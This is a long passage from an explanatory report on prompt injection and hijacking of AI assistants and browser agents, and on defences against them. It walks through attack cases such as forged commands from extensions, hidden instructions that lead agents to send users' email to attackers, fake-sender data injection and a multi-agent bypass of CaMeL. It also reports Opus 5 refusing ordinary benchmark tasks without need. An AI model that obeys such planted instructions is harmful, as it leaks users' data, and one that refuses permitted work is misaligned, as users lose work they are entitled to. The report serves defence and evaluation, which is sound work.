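Singleton was talking about how likely an attack was, and Wardle about how much damage one could do. Meta has a point about likelihood. The Mac app had been out for only five days when the fix arrived, and the attacker first had to run code on the victim's Mac. But that is easier than it sounds. In a trick called ClickFix, the attacker persuades the user to run a single command, with nothing to download or install, and Wardle said that this would be enough to hijack Muse. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*,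 points out that infostealers, which are malware that collects passwords and files, already get onto Macs. (A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before a fix exists.)

Removing the setting closed this route. Through Meta's reward programme, an outside researcher reported a separate flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

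### BragJack: orders from a trusted page

The browser attack came out on September 16, a few days before Wardle's. Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security named it BragJack and demonstrated it on Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, which are all browsers built on the open-source Chromium code, and on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

Forever Security describes each assistant as a "brain" on the vendor's servers and a "body" in the browser, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026). The brain chooses actions and the body carries them out, which can include clicking, taking screenshots or opening files, depending on the product. The two communicate through one of the vendor's web pages, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet, and the body accepts commands only from that page.

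This rule protects against other websites, because Site Isolation and the same-origin policy stop a hostile site from altering Google's page, but it doesn't protect against extensions. People install many extensions, such as ad blockers, to alter pages. Weizman's extension used two common permissions, to change web pages and to change the browser's network traffic, to put its own code into Google's page. The body then carried out the code's commands as if they came from Google.

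Extensions are not supposed to control the browser, but this one could do so through the assistant. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) distinguishes this technique, "Prompt Forcing", from classic prompt injection because the extension gives the agent its complete instructions. In one demonstration, an agent summarised the user's emails and sent them to the attacker.

### What differed by product

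The damage depended on what each company had allowed its assistant to do. This table combines Forever Security's results with the fixes and rewards that The Hacker News lists:

| Product | What the extension could do through the assistant | Known fix | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini Live) | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots | January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Read local files and browsing history, take screenshots, control the agent | None reported | $7,000 |
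| Edge | Control the agent | July 2, 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None reported | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None reported | $600 |

The Chrome flaw was the oldest. Weizman reported it in November 2025, while working for Unit 42, and described it publicly in March under the name GlicJack. The official description, which The Hacker News quotes, attributes the flaw to weak enforcement of Chrome's rules for WebView, a component that displays a web page inside another program or page. As a result, an extension could put code into a page that had special privileges. The flaw's severity score is 8.8, compared with 4.2 for the Edge flaw.

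The other three findings have no CVE number and rest on Forever Security's own account. Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic paid for the reports, which suggests the companies took them seriously but does not prove they fixed their products. Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft.

The Comet result is surprising because Perplexity had already blocked its agent from accessing local files. Either Weizman tested an older version or the extension got around the block, as Zenity had done.

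Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, but the article's text mentions a single click after installation. Either way, the attacker's extension already had to be running in the victim's browser. The researchers reported no attacks on real users.

### Browsers inside programmers' tools

Forever Security later found the same misplaced trust in the browsers built into five AI coding tools. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the makers had loosened normal browser rules so that the AI could preview a project or read a tab. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a developer who clicked on a file in a hostile project could expose the rest of the disk, including access keys. Anthropic and Microsoft rejected the reports, saying that developers are asked whether they trust a project before opening it, though Anthropic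 accepted a report that another company filed a day later. Weizman replied that everybody grants that trust because the tools are unusable without it. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on October 29.

### Has an attacker on the computer already won?

One objection to both cases is that malicious software was already running, and that an AI feature makes little difference once an attacker has compromised the computer.

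Some malicious extensions can do most of their harm without an assistant. Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, describes extensions that stole login details and emptied cryptocurrency wallets without needing one. 7AI's *CRXfiltrate* describes another group, disguised as colour pickers and ad blockers, that used the same network permission as BragJack to strip protections from web pages. Its operators could then run code on sites where employees had already logged in. An extension with that much access can read a mailbox by itself, so BragJack gained little by stealing email through the assistant. It also gained little from much of what it could do in Edge and Opera Neon, where it controlled the agent but had no access to files or the camera.

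An extension gained much more access in Chrome and Comet. Permission to change web pages does not let an extension search the user's disk or switch on the camera without asking, but it could do both through Gemini Live. Someone who installed an ad blocker might have accepted that it would see their browsing, but the permissions they approved did not mention a camera.

A browser extension with access to only one site can also use an assistant to reach others. The Hacker News warned that any extension able to alter claude.ai could give Claude for Chrome a forged task. Claude can open the user's mailbox, which an extension limited to claude.ai cannot do. By default the user would still have to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it would run immediately.

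The objection is even weaker on the Mac. Malware running under the user's account can do a lot of harm, but macOS restricts its access to the microphone, camera and other apps' data, and it normally can't get a phone's location just by being on the Mac. Muse could do these things if its user had given it permission. Singleton's description of the flaw as "privilege escalation" supports this answer, because the term means gaining rights that the attacker did not have before.

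Hijacking an assistant also saves the attacker work. Arntz notes that an ordinary infostealer has to find browser data, documents and chat histories separately, while a hijacked assistant may offer all of them through one signed-in interface. The attacker can ask for the user's tax return without knowing which folder or account it is in.

The user doesn't have to do anything obviously careless to let an attacker in. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with about 1.6 million installations, after researchers found a hidden, dormant data collector in it, according to The Hacker News. An extension can be useful for years before its user has any reason to distrust it, and an assistant added to the browser in the meantime may give the extension powers it didn't have when it was installed.

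## Training models and filters to resist hostile instructions

Training could not have protected Muse from Wardle's attack, because the forged commands arrived through the user's own connection. Most of the earlier attacks worked because a model followed instructions in text it should only have read. Companies try to prevent this by training the model to rank instructions by who gave them, training it on examples of attacks, or filtering content before it reaches the model.

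### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed teaching models an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool fetches. For this to work, the software first has to label each part of the input with its source. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that ordinary code can do this reliably, since a well-written library keeps untrusted text within its labeled section.

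The trainers then make up requests in which instructions from two sources conflict. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the accompanying data contains an instruction to give an anagram of "fire". The trainers label an answer with only the program as good and one that supplies the anagram as bad. Training on thousands of such pairs makes the model more likely to give good answers.

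Ranking instructions seems to work best when the conflict between them is obvious. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer, but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). This is probably because the hidden text in indirect attacks can look like a helpful part of the user's task.

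Some instructions in untrusted content should be followed. If Nadia asks her assistant to book the repairs listed in the caretaker's email, it must act on the list but ignore a line asking for her bank details. Chen and colleagues consider reliably telling the two apart an open problem, and their own training teaches the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

### Training against an attacker that keeps trying

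Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, used simple attacks prepared in advance, and its model learned to resist simple attacks. SecPO instead tailors the attacks to the model while it is learning, a method called adversarial training:

1. An attacking model proposes eight versions of a hostile instruction.
2. The model in training responds to each one.
3. A third model scores how far each response obeyed the instruction and suggests improvements.
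4. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the software trains the model on the best attack it found.

Chen and colleagues also changed the baseline used in training. Meta-SecAlign rewarded the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the original, undefended model did on the same poisoned text, which is an easy standard to beat. SecPO instead compares the model with the original's behaviour on the clean text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model is nine times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one when the text is poisoned, and 999 times as likely to give the good one when the text is clean. A half-trained model that is equally likely to give either answer has already improved ninefold by Meta-SecAlign's measure, so the pressure to improve further weakens. By SecPO's measure, its preference for the good answer is still too weak by a factor of 999.

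As a formula, this is the quantity that training tries to make small:

```
loss = -log σ( β × [ log( new(good | poisoned) / old(good | clean) )
                   - log( new(bad  | poisoned) / old(bad  | clean) ) ] )
```

Here "new" is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and "old" is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. Meta-SecAlign uses the same formula with "poisoned" in place of "clean".

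The researchers applied both methods to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden text tries to make an agent use a tool for the attacker:

| | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Success rate of an adaptive attacker with up to 800 attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
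| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The 8.8% is seven cases out of 80, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. But SecPO did about as well against three other adaptive attacks, and it caused no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks. Both changes helped on a separate test of following instructions, where the harder attacks alone cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new comparison cut it to 13.3%.

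The attacks that still worked tended to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's. In one, the attacker claimed in a project's instructions that the agent had to write and run an extra program before the tests would pass, much as Friendly Fire presented its hostile program as a security check. On another benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

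SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35. That increase would discourage someone who needs a new attack for each of a million people, but it is trivial for someone who wants one company's acquisition plans.

The method assumes that the software can already distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Many agents use step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers switched it off in Qwen and left reasoning models for later work.

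### Cleaning the content first

A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot retrain it but can filter its input. Many filters, like the one that missed EchoLeak, are classifiers that try to recognise hostile items. Blocking an entire item also removes anything the user needed from it.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes only the hostile part of fetched text. DataFilter is a small language model that takes the user's request and the fetched text and returns a cleaned copy of the text, which the main model receives instead of the original.

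DataFilter needs the user's request because commands are common in harmless text. An email headed "TODOs for the week" consists mostly of commands, and a filter that deleted them all would leave little to summarise. The researchers trained DataFilter on clean and poisoned examples, each paired with the text it should return, to teach it to remove commands only when they were irrelevant to the user's task.

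On average across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut the attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced usefulness by about 1%. A rival filter that uses an OpenAI model to find injections let 5.9% of them through and reduced usefulness by 4.1%. DataFilter works with any model and can be switched off when there is no untrusted content.

DataFilter is designed to delete injected commands, but not every injection is a command. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to plant misleading information instead, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software as the fix. Such a report contains no command for the filter to delete. Because DataFilter is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, an attacker can also look for wording that gets past it.

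Wang and colleagues tested several known types of attack, but none that optimise their wording against the target, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks may get through. Their 2.2% figure should therefore be compared with the first row of the SecPO table, not the second.

### Why the tester has to adapt

Those two rows show that Meta-SecAlign was hardly better than no defence at all against an attacker who adjusted each attempt in light of the last. A buyer who saw only the 2.2% result for the fixed attack would think it had nearly solved the problem. A real attacker can study a product for weeks, as Zenity did with Comet. Testing against a list of old attacks shows only whether the defence stops attacks that its designers may already have seen. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise says that weak attacks "do little to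 inform us" about a system's vulnerability.

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how widespread this mistake was. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Chen and colleagues rebuilt one of those attacks for their AgentDojo test, so SecPO's seven failures in 80 reflect a year's progress rather than an easier test.

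Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier result in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They tested direct attacks, in which a user tries to extract secrets from the developer's instructions. The attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed completely, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. Only a check in ordinary code, which blocked any answer containing text from the developer's instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

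That perfect score partly reflects how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. They counted one only when a secret or a passage from the instructions appeared word for word, which is almost exactly what the check blocks. An encoded secret, like the data in ShadowLeak, would have passed the check without being counted as a leak. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. They tested warnings, labels and input filters added to an existing model, without retraining it as SecPO does. Their study is good evidence that a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is, but it provides little evidence about adversarial training.

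### What the makers report

Developers publish many of their test results in the system cards that accompany new models. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI attacker it trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives those for its successor. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from reports on its system cards by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

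| Model and date (2026) | Test | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
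| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-Red, average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-Red, average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

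The security company Gray Swan tests models for several developers. Both makers have since released newer models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17.

Most rows in this table measure different things, so the table is not a ranking. Browser agents and coding agents face different attacks, and the same model can do well as one and badly as the other. Opus 4.6 blocked all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in computer use, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. Some figures also include the maker's extra safeguards, while others are for the model alone.

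How successes are counted matters just as much. In a browser test of the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded with safeguards on. That rate could mean that the attacker succeeded at least once in every environment, or that the successes were concentrated in a few environments and most resisted every attempt.

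Even testing models on the same attacks does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues report 7.6% for their small model on one benchmark, against 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but each model ran inside different agent software. The two Gray Swan results in the table are the closest to comparable, and they favour Opus 5, but the two companies published them separately, and the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

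An outside test is also more informative than one that resembles the training. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, and the success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell about 18-fold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Astra is clearly harder to hijack than Sol, but the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar attacker.

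### From one attempt to many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give about 95%. The attempts can target different people. A thief who sends one email to each of 300 employees needs only one of their assistants to obey. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, the thief would have about a 47% chance with 300 emails and would need about 1,400 to reach 95%.

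Real attempts are rarely independent. Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% rate for a single attempt, so the formula predicts about 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If, in an extreme case, an attack always worked in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, its average success rate would be 10% after one attempt on each and still 10% after a thousand. Sending the same text to the same model again may also achieve little, and a company that notices the first few attempts can block the sender.

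Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. In Deep and colleagues' tests, the attacker got almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then suddenly obtained the secrets. Estimating p from the early rounds would have made the defence look much safer than it was.

For these reasons, the formula can't convert one company's figure into another's. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% per attempt would imply about 44% within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 27.0%. Astra's 0.21% would imply about 3%, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%. A system card is much more useful if it gives the success rate after 1, 15 and 200 attempts instead of a single average.

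### Can training solve the problem?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was comparing prompt injection to the social engineering of employees. Employers can train staff to recognise fraud, but they don't expect the training to work every time.

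The argument for more training is that it keeps making attacks less successful. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on automatically generated attacks without significantly harming its performance on normal tasks. The success rate of one adaptive attack on an email assistant then fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, according to SecurityWeek. That was still far too high, but Astra and Opus 5 have since brought rates below 10% on harder tests. Chen and colleagues say their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure.

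The evidence does not show that Opus 5 has solved the problem for browsers, though The Decoder's headline suggests it may already have. No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers will also choose the scenarios that suit them.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions can also make it less useful. On a benchmark of 60 ordinary tasks, Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attributed much of the gap to unnecessary refusals by Opus 5, which completed one task fewer than the much smaller, undefended Qwen model. They do not think prompt injection is solved.

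The researchers hope to give defenders a lasting advantage by having the best models refuse to write attacks for strangers while helping authorised testers. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models already refuse, but Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models do not. The advantage may be small, because the researchers' published attack tool runs on cheap MiniMax and DeepSeek models that attackers could also use.

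David C is right that training cannot offer the guarantee that a parameterised query does. The query stops every SQL injection through it, including those nobody has thought of, whereas training lowers a success rate that testers can measure only with the attacks they try. A low rate is still worth having, because it makes mass attacks less profitable and gives a company more failed attempts to notice. But it is not enough for an assistant that could send the payroll file to anyone who tries 1,400 times. That assistant also needs limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as those in Google's CaMeL design.

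## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Even if training and filters fail and the model obeys an attacker, it can act only through ordinary software. That software controls which tools the model may call, which data those tools can reach and which outside addresses they can contact. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that the model has been hijacked. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so they look for more restricted agents that would still be useful.

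### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a short test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted content.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The list resembles the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

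In Meta's example, a mail assistant reads a spam message that contains instructions to forward the inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to the real inbox, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. The last option would probably inconvenience the user least, because people mostly write to people they know.

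An agent can also change properties partway through a session. It might research a question on the open web, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files. It must not get the connection back, because the web pages are still in its input.

Meta published the rule about five months before it announced the support assistant that gave away Instagram accounts. That assistant took requests from strangers, had access to the account recovery system and could start a password reset. Under the rule, it needed a reliable check, which it lacked.

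The false message in bunq's app needed only A and B, so the rule would not have prevented it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not deal with misinformation in an agent's answers.

### Six design patterns and what they cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build a restricted agent:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
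| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through fetched content | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Alter the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email | Tasks in which each step depends on the last result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged | Tasks that do not split into separate documents |
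| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt what the reading model returns | Tasks in which the planner needs to see the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task in advance | Alter the values the program handles | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier search for information | Answers that take account of how the user put the question |

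Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. If the assistant is an ordinary agent, instructions in one hostile file could make it send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get the hostile file wrongly counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

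Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a mail assistant would lose little usefulness by planning its steps in advance, because incoming mail should rarely determine those steps. But the assistant would still not be safe. If the user asks it to answer the attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the model put private data into the reply, perhaps in characters the user cannot see.

### How CaMeL handles a request

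Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, in 2025. It combines the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed two years earlier, with a program written in advance and a record of where every piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted content.
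2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address. The planning model does not see the value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
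5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose that Ines tells her assistant, "Send the file Bob asked for to the address in his notes." The notes are in a shared document, which an attacker can also edit. The planning model might write this:

```
notes   = open_notes("Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
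name    = quarantined_model("Which file did Bob ask for?", notes)
file    = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Ines's company has a policy that the assistant may send a file only to people who already have permission to open it. The table shows what happens if the attacker's text fools the quarantined model:

| What the attacker adds to the notes | With the program alone | With the policy as well |
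|---|---|---|
| An order to send the payroll file to the attacker too | Blocked, because the program has no such step | Blocked |
| A false address for Bob | The attacker gets the file | Blocked |
| A request for the payroll file in Bob's name | Bob gets the payroll file | Blocked, unless Bob may open it |
| The name of an outdated contract that Bob may open | Bob gets the wrong contract | Bob gets the wrong contract |

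Separating the two models therefore stops the attacker from adding a step, but only the policy protects the values used in the steps. Writing a good policy is hard. This policy also blocks Ines's genuine request if nobody has shared the file with Bob yet. A policy that rejected every address from an untrusted source would always block her request, because she told the assistant to take the address from the notes. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule of this kind for direct messages as an example. When a policy blocks a request, the software has to refuse it or ask Ines.

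CaMeL also cannot handle a request such as "do whatever Bob asks in his notes", because the planning model would have to read the notes to know which steps to write. And if Ines asks for a summary, the attacker can still make it false. The program would run exactly as planned, and the phishing message would appear in the answer, as it did at bunq.

### Data that pretends to come from someone else

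Besides writing a false address in the notes, an attacker can make part of one email look to the model like a separate email from somebody else, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Software normally marks where each message and each sender's name begins and ends, often with brackets and quotation marks. If someone types these characters into a message, the software adds a backslash to show that they are only text. An ordinary program then treats them as text, but a language model often mistakes them for real markers. Across six models, 31 to 43% of such attacks succeeded on data in JSON, a common format for exchanging information between programs.

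In Ines's case, the attacker could write a paragraph that looks like a new entry by Bob. The paragraph would contain no instruction for a filter to detect and would not change the plan. Choi and colleagues conclude that separating the two models does not stop this attack. Tracking the source of each value can stop it, but only with correct, detailed labels and a well-written policy. They add that tracking at this level of detail often makes an agent less useful, particularly on large, untidy material such as web pages.

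### How much work CaMeL still gets done

Several research groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark Chen and colleagues used for SecPO. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, compared with about 2.4 to 2.6 million for two other defences that limit the system around the model.

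All three papers present rivals to CaMeL, so their researchers had little reason to get the best performance out of it. CaMeL's performance depends heavily on the setup. An ordinary agent can call a tool and see the result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for results it has not seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore had to add a description of each tool's output, as the original evaluation had done, before CaMeL could do reasonably well.

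With those descriptions, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed in a test of multi-step professional work by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so this group had the opposite incentive. But a model better at programming plausibly also writes better plans.

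The attack success rates are weaker evidence of CaMeL's value. In another of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, probably because the attacks were fixed in advance. CaMeL adds a limit that repeated attempts cannot overcome. If the program has no step that sends the payroll file, an attacker who tries 1,400 different wordings in the notes still cannot add that step.

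### Gaps that later work found

The limit can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies switched on. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated the hidden text as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to an outside address.

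Gemini's calendar agent had passed event titles to its main model in much the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has some request for which untrusted text can change the plan. Their remedy gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it in their tests, and it lowered the two strongest models' task completion rates by less than one further percentage point.

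*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a subtler leak. Suppose a program sets a label to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" only if a private note mentions a merger. If the note doesn't, CaMeL's interpreter skips that line and never marks the label as depending on private data. An outsider who later receives "routine" learns that the note doesn't mention a merger. The leak is very small, but it shows that CaMeL's tracking has no complete mathematical proof.

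Nikolaou and colleagues object that CaMeL checks tool calls one at a time, while the program is already running. It has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket you open", and a program may run for an hour before a policy blocks its last step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the program before it starts. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

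Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect. A policy can examine "send this file to Bob", but it can't evaluate "click at this point" without an image of the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model writes a program in advance that covers each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, but 28% with one attempt.

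An attacker can still choose among the steps in the plan. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan had a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Having other models check the screen did not reliably prevent this.

### What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI limits ChatGPT in a simpler way. An optional setting removes most of the ways ChatGPT can send data out, rather than trying to recognise attacks. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on June 4.

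According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, its current help page, the setting has these effects:

- ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so the attacker's server receives no request.
- It may not show pictures in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Deep Research and Agent Mode are off.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and users can't let code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, use the network.
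- On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through connected apps, where these conflict with its protections.

These limits would have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research, and the planted memory that leaked conversations through invisible images. They would also stop an attacker from learning a name by having the assistant open one page per letter, because the attacker would have no log of those visits to read. Anthropic's rule against following links in Claude's web tool is a narrower limit of the same kind.

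Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or prevent file uploads. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong, so an attacker could still plant a false medical history or a phone number to call. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, which has its own list of permitted sites. In organisation-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, so the administrator has to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises against apps that can write anything an attacker might see.

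Users can also switch the setting off for a single chat. This makes it less of a nuisance, but an attacker could presumably use a false answer to ask them to switch it off.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because ordinary code enforces it, but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI doesn't quite dispute this. In February it said most users did not need the setting and recommended it for people such as executives and security teams. That may be a fair estimate of who is likely to be attacked, but someone who connects a mailbox full of medical letters also has a lot to lose.

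### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

A company can limit the damage an agent can do by giving it only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. An assistant that answers questions about a calendar does not need permission to delete events, even if its user can delete them.

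Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a standard command for finding files can also run programs on the files it finds, so they advise giving the agent a tool that can only search. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM describe breaking into two unnamed commercial products in 2025. One was an assistant that proposes fixes for reported software faults. Its developers had allowed only certain commands and excluded obviously dangerous ones, but two of the permitted commands, including the file-finding command, had little-known options that could start any program.

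The sandbox failed to contain the damage. The researchers connected from inside it to their own server and reached storage that held copies of other projects. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The other product, a platform for building chatbots, also let programs contact any outside address and left files from earlier sessions on the machine. In one test, the model identified a program as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

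Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents under accounts with few rights, removing passwords and keys from the sandbox, and blocking all outbound connections except to approved addresses. Each measure would have made their attacks harder. But stolen data can still leave through an approved address, as it did from Copilot through Bing and from Claude through Anthropic's own file server.

### When the user is the last check

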